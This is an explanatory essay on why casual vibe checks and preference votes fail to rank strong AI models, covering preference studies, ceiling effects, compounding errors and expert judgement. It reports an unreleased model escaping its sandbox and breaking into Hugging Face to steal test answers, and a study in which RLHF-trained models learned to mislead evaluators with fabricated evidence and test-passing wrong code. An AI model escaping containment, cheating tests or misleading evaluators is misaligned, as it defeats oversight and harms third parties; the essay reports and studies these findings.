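The overall vote was close partly because people wanted different things from the same kind of conversation. One evaluator, who had asked for practical advice, thought GPT-4o gave too much emotional padding and preferred GPT-5's constructive strategies. Another found GPT-5's advice useful and logical but said talking to GPT-4o was like talking to a friend. Both noticed a real difference between the models, but their votes would cancel out in the total.

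Surge AI deliberately left out science and advanced reasoning and asked for prompts about things like sensitive life advice, venting and casual conversation. The study is therefore almost no evidence of which model was more capable. Surge AI says it paid for the work itself and did not collaborate with any lab, but a finding that AI companies need more human feedback on personality suits its business.

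### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) report in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* that people tended to prefer the output of GPT-3.5 to that of GPT-4o, a newer model that does better on most benchmarks. If these preferences were judgements of capability, they would be badly wrong.

A team from the freelancing marketplace Upwork hired professional writers to compose realistic dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Language models read each dialogue up to a certain point and wrote the next line. Five annotators saw the writer's line next to one model's line, without knowing where either came from. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's line was a reasonable way to continue. GPT-3.5 ranked above GPT-4o because its lines were rated closer to what a human had written, but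 the annotators never compared the two models directly.

The scoring rules also penalized long answers. Annotators could give a model's line no more than 3 out of 5 for content if it contained everything in the writer's line but was wordier or more detailed. The team examined 60 turns on which the two models' scores differed and found that GPT-4o tended to be more verbose and less engaging. Someone who wants a thorough answer rather than a short, natural reply might prefer the replies that lost points.

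Annotators sensibly gave the lowest scores to random replies and the highest to paraphrases of the writer's own line. They also scored GPT-5 higher than the older models on content and style. But asking them whether a reply was reasonable barely separated the models, because they accepted more than 80% of each model's replies.

### Missing an error or not minding it

These votes may not be mistakes, because a vote for the weaker model is an error only if the voter was trying to pick the more capable one. Karpathy asked his followers which answer was better, not which model was more capable, and the prompts were for jokes and poems, so the poll measured taste. Surge AI's headline result measured taste in personality. OpenAI's testers expressed preferences on a mixture of queries, some of which may have had right answers, but OpenAI published no separate measure of correctness. Subasic and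 colleagues measured resemblance to a human writer.

Of these studies, only the one by Fradkin and colleagues compares people's choices with a separate measure of accuracy, so it offers the best evidence on what people can tell apart. That evidence is still indirect, because Arena users choose the answer they like, and someone who picks an answer that scored 7 over one that scored 10 may have missed the error or noticed it and not minded.

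The data contain some clues about which is more common. Users almost never choose an answer that scores 0, so most of them care about accuracy when an answer is completely wrong. Accuracy has less influence on the kinds of prompt where people favor long, heavily formatted answers. A typical step toward such prompts lowers the win rate of an answer scoring 10 over one scoring 7 from 57% to 54%. This may be because errors are harder to find in a long answer, or because the people who write those prompts care more about a clear layout or thorough coverage, but the votes can't distinguish the two explanations.

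The distinction makes little difference when the votes are used to rank capability. Votes that hardly respond to small errors are weak evidence about which model makes fewer of them, even if the voters haven't made a mistake.

If Arena users see small errors but ignore them, someone doing a vibe check to judge capability could do much better than 57% just by paying attention to accuracy. If the users don't see the errors, paying attention won't be enough, and the person will need a way to check the answers.

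A direct test would show people pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct, then ask which answer they prefer and which they think is right. This would distinguish people who recognize the correct answer but care more about something else from people who can't tell which answer is correct.

In a pilot study, Subasic and colleagues tried asking annotators which of two replies was more reasonable, with no right answer to check against. They dropped the idea because people struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. The annotators found it easier to say whether a single reply made sense.

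## Why ordinary prompts hide the differences between strong models

Strong models give sensible answers to most of what people ask, and a test on which every model does well can't rank them. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. Item response theory, the statistics behind many school and university exams, explains it with a simple formula.

### The ceiling effect

Item response theory estimates how able each test-taker is and how difficult each question is, and puts both on one scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes in a study of language models that grade short answers. If θ is a test-taker's ability and b is a question's difficulty, the chance of success is:

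P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability pulls ahead. Two models with abilities of 2 and 3 would have these success rates:

| Difficulty of the task | Model with ability 2 | Model with ability 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 2.5 (hard) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| 7 (far too hard) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

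The gap in ability between the models is the same in every row, but it is easy to see only on the hard task. With the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, a user would need about 1,500 easy tasks per model to detect the difference, or about 65 hard ones. Tasks that are far too hard are as uninformative as easy ones, because both models nearly always fail.

A task reveals most about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. So the best tasks for comparing two strong models are those that they fail about half the time. Few people have such tasks at hand, since they tend to stop asking a chatbot for things it often gets wrong. They also can't easily tell how difficult a prompt is for a model. Researchers estimate difficulty from the results of many models, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for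 Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than a large sample of human test-takers.

The ceiling can also make steady progress look like stagnation. On the easy task, models with abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 would succeed 88%, 95%, 98% and 99% of the time. Ability rises by the same amount each time, but the gain in success rate shrinks from seven percentage points to one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI put models and benchmarks on a single scale and found that the models' estimated capability had risen linearly over time, even though its method did not use dates.

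### How easy everyday prompts are

Most everyday prompts seem too easy to reveal differences between strong models. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) used a million real chat and reasoning queries to test more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer. The models could successfully answer 88.7% of the queries. The study measured success by comparing their answers with those of frontier models, so it could have missed errors that both made. It also covered only single questions, not long conversations or projects. Still, if models this small can answer nearly nine in ten such queries, two frontier models will seldom differ in whether they can answer one.

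Hard prompts are a minority on Arena too. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) from Arena, then called LMArena, classes about a third of users' prompts as hard and only 5.5% as expert, based on how specific they are and the depth of reasoning they need. At that rate, a random sample of five prompts has a 75% chance of including no expert prompt, and a sample of 20 has a 32% chance. If the gap between the two models were the same on expert prompts as on the hard task in the table, and the same on all other prompts as on the easy task, the expert prompts would produce more than half of the overall gap.

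LMArena reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply than ordinary ones, and its *Studying the Frontier* recommends them for comparing frontier models. This is evidence that difficulty matters, but it comes from votes, so the models may differ more sharply in what people prefer and not necessarily in what they get right.

Even tests designed to be difficult often fail to separate the strongest models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest achievable score and their scores no longer reliably distinguish them. The study examined 60 widely used benchmarks, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 29 of them showed high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the rate was 43%.

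### Small differences compound in long tasks

Two models that look equal on short tasks can perform very differently on long ones. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of completing t steps without an error is pᵗ. A model that is 99% reliable per step will then complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable will do so 90% of the time.

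In a one-step chat, the two models would seem almost identical. A user would need about 1,060 prompts per model to detect the difference, but only about a dozen tasks of 100 steps. The long tasks help because each one combines a hundred small chances of failure into one result that is easy to notice. They don't provide more information per step, since the dozen tasks contain roughly as many steps as the 1,060 prompts.

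Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given success rate, s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one that is 99.9% reliable has the same chance of completing a 693-step task.

To test this on real models, the team designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the team named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. The larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

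The team then gave frontier models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If accuracy were the same at every step, Gemini 2.5 Pro would get 99.81% of steps right and GPT-5 would get 99.99%. Nobody would notice a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in a chat, but here GPT-5's limit is 18 times as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

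Real work doesn't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that models became less accurate as a task went on, partly because having their own earlier mistakes in context made new ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Agents can also catch and repair some errors, for example by running a program's tests, so the formula can make long tasks look harder than they are. The team's task is also artificial, since people who needed to add 2,000 numbers would use a spreadsheet. The team regards success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. The evaluation group METR measures performance on those more directly.

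The factor of 18 therefore won't carry over to programming or office work, but the general problem will, because a one-step chat can't show whether a model will correct its own mistakes or still be on track after an hour.

### Puzzles and trick questions

Many people try to get around the ceiling by asking a question that earlier models got wrong. The riddle about the ball in the box, for example, used to show whether a model could keep track of objects. Goedecke thinks current models are too strong for obvious puzzles like this. He argues that the more devious puzzles now needed reveal less about how strong a model is.

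A more flexible version of the Rasch model shows how a question can be hard without being informative. It multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a number, a, that sets how steeply success rises with ability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The earlier examples all had a = 1. A trick question could have the same difficulty as the hard task, 2.5, but with a = 0.2. The two models would then get it right 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, a gap of five points instead of 24. Goedecke has similarly noticed that plenty of strong models struggle with particular trick questions for no obvious reason.

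A wrong answer to a trick question reveals a weakness that may matter to someone whose work involves similar wording, but it is weak evidence about the model's other abilities. A correct answer to a famous puzzle is also weak evidence, because the model may have seen the solution in its training data.

### The pelican on a bicycle

Willison's pelican test was at first a better choice than most. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Willison says he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such drawings existed for models to learn from. The task also requires some sense of geometry, and few early models could draw a bicycle frame correctly. To Willison's surprise, for about a year the models that drew better pelicans were generally the better models.

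That connection failed in April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released new models on the same day. Willison (2026) reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 running on his laptop drew the frame correctly, while Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.7 got it wrong twice. He then tried a flamingo on a unicycle, a backup test he had kept secret, and preferred Qwen's drawing again. But he very much doubted that Qwen3.6 was the more powerful or useful model.

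By July, Willison (2026) considered the link between a model's pelican drawings and its overall quality "mostly severed" (*Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was drawing better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, though he didn't think it was comparable to Fable overall.

The Rasch model doesn't fit these results because it gives each AI model a single ability, and real models have many. Drawing in code is a narrow skill, and a company can improve it without improving its model much at anything else. A ceiling effect can't explain the results, since Opus 4.7 clearly had room to improve.

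Companies could also train their models for the test itself. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that they would get caught because he would try other animals on other vehicles. Castillo systematically tested 48 combinations of animal and vehicle, collecting three drawings of each combination from each of seven models, and had a language model rate the 1,008 drawings out of 5. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, and no model drew it significantly better than that model's other drawings would predict.

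His experiment could easily have missed an improvement of less than about 0.6 points. It also couldn't detect whether a company had trained its model on SVG drawing in general, because that would improve all 48 combinations. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, his feed of posts on the subject, Willison (2026) says Google's staff have worked on SVG specifically, so an excellent pelican from Gemini may mostly show that Gemini is good at SVG. The models also recognize the test. When he gave it to Claude Haiku 5.5, its reasoning began by calling it "the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test".

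Willison still finds the pelican test useful for comparing models from the same family, or one model at different reasoning settings. GPT-6 Astra drew much better pelicans than GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-6.1 Sol's were not notably different from those of the GPT-6 models. The test also exposed a fault in Claude Opus 5.5, which twice planned the drawing for so long at its highest reasoning setting that it reached its output limit without producing a picture. Willison concluded that the setting was effectively useless, which is a reasonable concern but doesn't help rank the model against others.

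He thinks the pelican test's biggest limitation is that it doesn't show whether a model can use tools reliably as a conversation grows longer, which he considers the most important ability in today's models.

### The reception of GPT-5

Goedecke cites GPT-5 as a model whose strengths people were slow to notice. He writes that the mood at its launch was very negative and the consensus was that the model wasn't strong. Three months later, he considered GPT-5 and its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, very strong at agentic work, in which a model uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. GPT-5-Codex had become his favorite for programming. He found it slower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but better at hard problems.

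He says it took him months to find this out because he had to test the model on real work. He usually gives a model a task that he is also doing himself, because otherwise he wouldn't know whether its solution was any good. This takes time, which he wastes if the model turns out to be poor, so he hesitates to try every new release.

Goedecke's account fits the argument that quick prompts miss what a model can do in long tasks, but doesn't prove that argument. OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, which it had trained specifically for programming, more than a month after GPT-5. The newer model scored 51.3% on OpenAI's own test of restructuring code, compared with 33.9% for GPT-5, according to Willison's notes on the release. Part of what Goedecke came to value therefore didn't exist at launch, and the early critics can't be faulted for missing it. Some of their complaints were about losing GPT-4o's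 warmth, or about answers that came from GPT-5's weaker settings, rather than about agentic programming. Goedecke's later opinion is also an impression, though one based on much harder tasks.

Willison describes a similar delay with the models of November 2025. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he recalls that the model considered best, "depending mostly on vibes", changed five times around then. His talk, as quoted in *Link* (2026), says the real news was that coding agents had become good, which took a little while to become clear. In January, Willison had suggested that small improvements had moved the models past an "invisible capability line", so that they could solve much harder programming problems. Such a line could arise because errors compound over many steps. Raising reliability per step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly change a chat, but it would raise the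 success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 61%.

### If nobody can see the difference, does it matter?

If someone uses AI only for a fixed set of easy tasks, and none of their prompts shows a difference between two models, the difference doesn't matter to them. Someone who only wants help with polite emails and dinner recipes gains nothing from a model that is better at mathematics research, and can sensibly choose whichever is cheaper, faster or more pleasant. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K3 cost its author about 40% less than Claude Opus, and suggests that many users may not care about the remaining difference in quality. The author still kept Opus because it felt more dependable when the work got difficult.

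The argument is weaker for people who might want to delegate longer tasks. They ask for what they expect a model can do, and their expectations come from older models. Someone who has only asked for single functions won't discover that one model can now build the whole program and another can't. That difference affects how much they could delegate, even if it doesn't affect their current work.

Rare but serious errors are another exception. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux's description of a bug in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, and deleted the real home folder by mistake. Suppose one agent makes an error this serious in one task in 1,000 and another in one task in 10,000. Someone who tries 20 tasks on each will probably see no such error from either. But over a year of 5,000 tasks,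 they should expect about five from the first agent and one every two years from the second.

Finally, some differences matter to people who never use the model. Ordinary users don't try to find out whether a model can break into computer systems, so they learn almost nothing about this ability. Developers test for it separately, and the results affect how they release a model. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 5 as close to Claude Opus 4.8 in general performance, but Willison notes that, according to its safety documentation, Sonnet 5 was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos 5. He thinks this helps explain why the US government didn't block its release.

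Willison (2026) reported in July that an unreleased OpenAI model, with its safeguards switched off, had broken out of its isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, believed that a freely available model from 2025 could have done something similar with the right software around it. If he was right, the incident is weak evidence that the new model was stronger than older ones, but it would also mean that people had been chatting for a year with models capable of such an attack without noticing.

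## Why answers beyond the judge's own knowledge are hard to rate

A prompt that is hard enough to separate two strong models may also be too hard for the user to judge. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, Goedecke describes asking two anonymous models on Arena about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India. He got two long, detailed answers that broadly agreed. One stressed that Cornwallis wanted a class of Indian landowners who would strengthen British control of the countryside, while the other stressed that he wanted to prevent an Indian-born class from directly influencing the administration. Goedecke didn't know which point mattered more, so he couldn't say which answer was better.

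### Errors above and below one's own level

Goedecke starts with conversations between people, where you can tell that someone is less smart than you, but not how much smarter than you someone is. You can see a less smart person miss your points, get confused or contradict themselves. A smarter person's mistakes are harder to spot. They may say things that confuse you, but that isn't a reliable sign of intelligence, because nonsense would confuse you too, and a smart person who explains things at your level won't confuse you at all.

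Goedecke thinks the same is true of AI models. GPT-3.5 was clearly less smart than most people who used it. GPT-4 was probably about as good as the average person in its strongest subjects, and he believes GPT-5 is better than the average person in most subjects. If each step was equally large, users would have noticed a big improvement as the models caught up with them and very little afterwards, so steady progress would feel like a plateau.

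Judges would also perceive a plateau if models had really stopped improving, so that perception is poor evidence for or against steady progress.

Goedecke compares the problem to chess. He isn't a strong player and would lose to engines from the early 1980s. Modern engines are rated about twice as high, but without an objective measure of chess ability, he would think progress had stalled soon after he started losing every game.

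The Elo system, which chess players use to rate each other, shows how abrupt this plateau would be. A player's expected score is the share of points they should win, with a draw worth half a point:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((engine's rating − player's rating) / 400))

When a chess engine's rating improves from 600 to 1,400, the expected score of a player rated 1,000 against it falls from 91% to 9%, which anyone would notice. When the engine improves from 1,400 to 3,600, a gain nearly three times as large, the player's expected score falls only from 9% to almost zero.

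In real life, the player could make the engines play each other. An engine rated 1,800 would score about one point in 30,000 games against one rated 3,600, and the player could easily see who won without understanding the moves. Goedecke rules this out in the thought experiment by supposing that no objective measure exists, so the analogy only covers tasks that have no objective result like checkmate.

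The argument also treats a person's level as a single number, and Goedecke deliberately sets aside whether it is one. A model can be far above a user in law and below them in their own job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. So people who know a job well can find fault with the strongest models, at least in some kinds of work.

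### Checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 works. Computer scientists call a large class of problems NP because their solutions are quick to check, however hard they are to find. If most requests to AI models were like this, users could rank models far more capable than themselves.

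Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) offer a theory in *Pseudointelligence* that is compatible with both this principle and Goedecke's argument. They start from the idea that a coin toss is random only relative to an observer. An observer with sensors and a fast computer might predict a toss that is unpredictable to the naked eye. Similarly, they argue, a claim that a model has some ability means little unless it specifies who is testing the model and with what resources.

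In their formal version, an evaluator questions a system and then accepts or rejects it as having the ability. The evaluator can distinguish a model from the real thing if the acceptance rates differ by more than some threshold, ε:

|P(accepts the model) − P(accepts the real thing)| > ε

If ε is 5 percentage points and an evaluator can't distinguish either of two models from a real expert, the models' acceptance rates can differ by at most 10 points, even if one model is far better. This is Goedecke's problem in mathematical form. But an evaluator who gets a new tool, such as a program that tests code, is in effect a different evaluator and may be able to tell the models apart. Murty and colleagues conclude that as developers spend more on models, they should also spend more on evaluation. Their paper is a framework rather than an experiment, and it doesn't calculate how large that increase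 should be.

Whether the user can judge an answer above their level therefore depends on whether the task has a cheap check, and on what that check can miss:

| Task | How to check the answer | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Win a chess game | See who won | Very little |
| Write a formal proof | Run a proof-checking program | Whether the theorem is the one the user wanted |
| Write a program | Run it on test cases | Errors in cases that nobody tested |
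| Solve a physics problem with a known answer | Compare the answers | Mistakes in the reasoning |
| Review the literature | Look up every citation | Important papers that the review left out |
| Propose a research project | Carry out the project | Whether another project would have been better |
| Give strategic advice | Follow the advice and wait | What would have happened otherwise |

The checks become slower and less conclusive toward the bottom of the table. Even a very advanced physics problem can be easy to mark. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the results of TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research-level problems that would each typically take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Anyone with the answer key could have marked most of its work, but someone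 first had to solve the problems to produce the key. A score of 98% is also close to the maximum.

frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar division within AI safety research. In "number-go-up tasks", such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules, anyone can read the score. But researchers still have to decide which scores are worth improving, and some questions are hard to turn into a score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

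### When wrong answers become more convincing

A user who can't easily check an answer has to judge it by whether it looks right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when developers train a model to get people's approval. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a common way of training chatbots, a second program learns to predict which answers people will approve of, and the chatbot learns to give answers that this program scores highly.

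The team used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Human evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it on test cases they wrote. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, evaluated the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

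The team tried two versions of the reading task. One rewarded the model for arguments that would persuade human readers of these passages, and the other used a more general reward based on votes from Arena. In all three experiments, RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
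|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for persuasive arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall error rate in the first experiment rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

A worse model can rank higher by approval if evaluators accept more of its errors. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of correct programs. One model gets 60% of its programs right, and evaluators accept 29.6% of the wrong ones, so they approve about 66% in total. A more persuasive model gets only 50% right, but evaluators accept 47.9% of its wrong programs, so they approve 69% in total.

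After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Before RLHF, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the RLHF-trained model passed all three to five tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on the tests.

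In the programming experiment, evaluators could run the code, but a few simple tests missed errors that the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, would have caught. This is less surprising because the team had trained the model to pass the kind of check that evaluators used. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The reading experiments are better evidence that training on people's approval can produce convincing errors.

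Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the findings. When the team instead rewarded models for correct answers, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models were tiny by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the team didn't compare evaluators of different abilities. The study also doesn't quite test Goedecke's argument, because the reading questions weren't beyond the evaluators. People without a time limit had established the correct answers. The evaluators had too little time to check the answers. They were given three minutes, while the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read at a normal speed. Users doing vibe checks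 can run into the same problem even when they know the subject well.

### Whether subtler errors divide the judges

If better models make subtler errors, people marking their answers should disagree more often. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) looked for this pattern in *FFE-HALLU*, a study of Persian idioms and proverbs. In one task, six models had to translate 200 English idioms into equivalent Persian ones. Two native speakers labeled each answer as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as an expression that doesn't exist.

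The team says that stronger models produce more borderline cases, which naturally lowers agreement. Its translation results support this only in part:

| Model | Correct translations | Annotators' agreement | Agreement corrected for chance (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
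| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

Annotators agreed most often about Qwen, the weakest model, but they agreed less often about DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma than about the two strongest. The last column makes the pattern look almost the opposite of what the team describes. It shows Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

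About 94% of Qwen's translations were expressions that don't exist in Persian. Two people assigning labels at random in the right proportions would agree 89% of the time, so 95.9% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

The figures for a second task, in which models had to find an idiom with a given meaning, are harder to interpret. Qwen again had the highest agreement (94.0%, compared with 91.5% for GPT-4.1) and the lowest reported κ (0.58, compared with 0.84). But the label proportions that Hosseini and colleagues published imply a κ of about 0.87 for Qwen, which would be the highest of the six.

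The study therefore doesn't settle whether subtler errors divide judges. These percentages also count the easy cases where both annotators recognized a correct idiom, so a better test would look only at the wrong answers. The study does show that people with the right knowledge can judge the best of these models quite consistently. According to the study, only native speakers with a strong grounding in the culture could tell the subtlest fakes from real idioms.

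### Experts and laypeople judging AI answers

Experts don't always agree, but they seem to agree more than laypeople do. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, raters judged how much answers soothed the user, reframed the problem or endorsed what the user had said. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, agreement between two experts was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. Among laypeople, it was 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08. The gaps are large, but their exact sizes aren't reliable because the two groups' figures use different statistics and cover different numbers of answers.

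Experts may also value things that users don't notice. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) asked people to rate advice on problems such as stalking through a phone or an online account. Experts had labeled 22 of the answers "perfect", but participants did not rate these answers as significantly easier to act on. With so few answers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also agreed poorly with each other about how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow.

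Experts can agree and still be wrong, because people with the same training can share the same mistakes. It is hardest to tell whether they are right about a piece of advice when nobody finds out how it worked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters evaluated replies to 50 real requests for advice and rated GPT-4o slightly above the newer GPT-5 on almost every quality except sycophancy. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether GPT-4o gives better advice on such problems or the experts preferred its manner.

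Expertise is also of little use if the expert doesn't check the answer. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) observed 10 specialists judging an AI system's answers about academic papers. When the answers included full citations, only one specialist deliberately checked them. The others came across wrong citations only by accident. Looking up a citation takes little skill, so a careful layperson could have caught errors that most of these experts weren't looking for.

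### Experts judging research ideas

Research proposals can't be checked easily, and even experts struggle to rank them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

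Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't help, as agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when researchers reported strong confidence after the discussion. These cases made up 65 of the 353 comparisons, so for most pairs the experts gave no reliable sign of which proposal was better.

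The researchers may have done better than guessing even with an agreement rate of 53%. If one proposal in each pair is better and researchers make independent mistakes, two people who are each right 62% of the time will agree 53% of the time. By the same reasoning, 68% agreement would mean that each is right about 80% of the time. But if they share biases, they could agree often and still be wrong.

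To build a benchmark for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

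The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, but scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning setting. The others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at carrying out tasks. The models struggled partly because they focused too much on how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to.

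Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

*TASTE* measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Readers on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither side had a fair chance. One estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently couldn't search the web. Another wanted the models to debate each other, as the researchers had.

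Experts have done no better when there was a real outcome to predict. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which experts predicted which of two research ideas had worked better in experiments. The test covered 45 pairs of ideas across five topics, and five experts judged the pairs in each topic. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, while a language model system built for the task was right 64.4% of the time. Because the test is small, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be above 60%, but it is unlikely to be as high as 70%.

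The study also reports that the best expert on each topic scored 60.0% on average. This is no evidence of skill, because the researchers chose the best expert after seeing the results. If five people each tossed coins to judge nine pairs of ideas, the highest scorer would get about 69% right on average.

Other experts have found it similarly hard to rank research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), graduate students who had reviewed papers compared a model's proposals with ones derived from published work. The model won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. All three judges agreed only 5–12% of the time, while three people choosing at random between a win, a tie and a loss would agree 11% of the time.

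AI judges can agree with each other much more than human experts do, but this doesn't make them more accurate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed points made in reviews of scientific papers. Agreement between scientists about which points were significant was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement between AI models was at least 0.83, yet the models agreed with the scientists only about as well as the scientists agreed with each other. The models seem to share a standard that differs from the human one, and the agreement figures can't show which standard is better.

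These studies suggest that expertise helps most when it lets the judge check something, such as whether an idiom exists or whether a program handles an unusual case, and much less when the judge has to predict something that only an experiment could reveal. Anthropic gives a related reason for using benchmarks to decide whether its automated researchers have fixed a problem in a model, which is that a human judge might miss errors.

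*TasteVal* (2026) applies this idea to research skill by scoring the results of experiments instead of asking experts which plan they prefer. To set a human standard, the team recruited 24 people with research experience related to their tasks. Each spent 4–16 hours studying the relevant field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time and computing budgets, and the best result became the expert score. A layperson could compare a model's result with that score in seconds, but only because experts had spent hours or days producing it.

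## How style, reputation and expectation sway the judge

Someone who can't check an answer often decides whether to believe it by how it reads and which model wrote it. The fourth premise of the argument against vibe checks is that a model's style and reputation can vary independently of its capability. If they tracked capability, a vibe check could work even on answers beyond the user's own knowledge.

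### Why good signs stop being informative

Length, fluency, confidence and references are reasonable clues when a person is writing. Someone who gives a long, orderly answer with sources has probably looked the question up. Bayes' rule gives the value of such a clue:

Odds that the answer is right, given the clue = odds before × P(clue if right) / P(clue if wrong)

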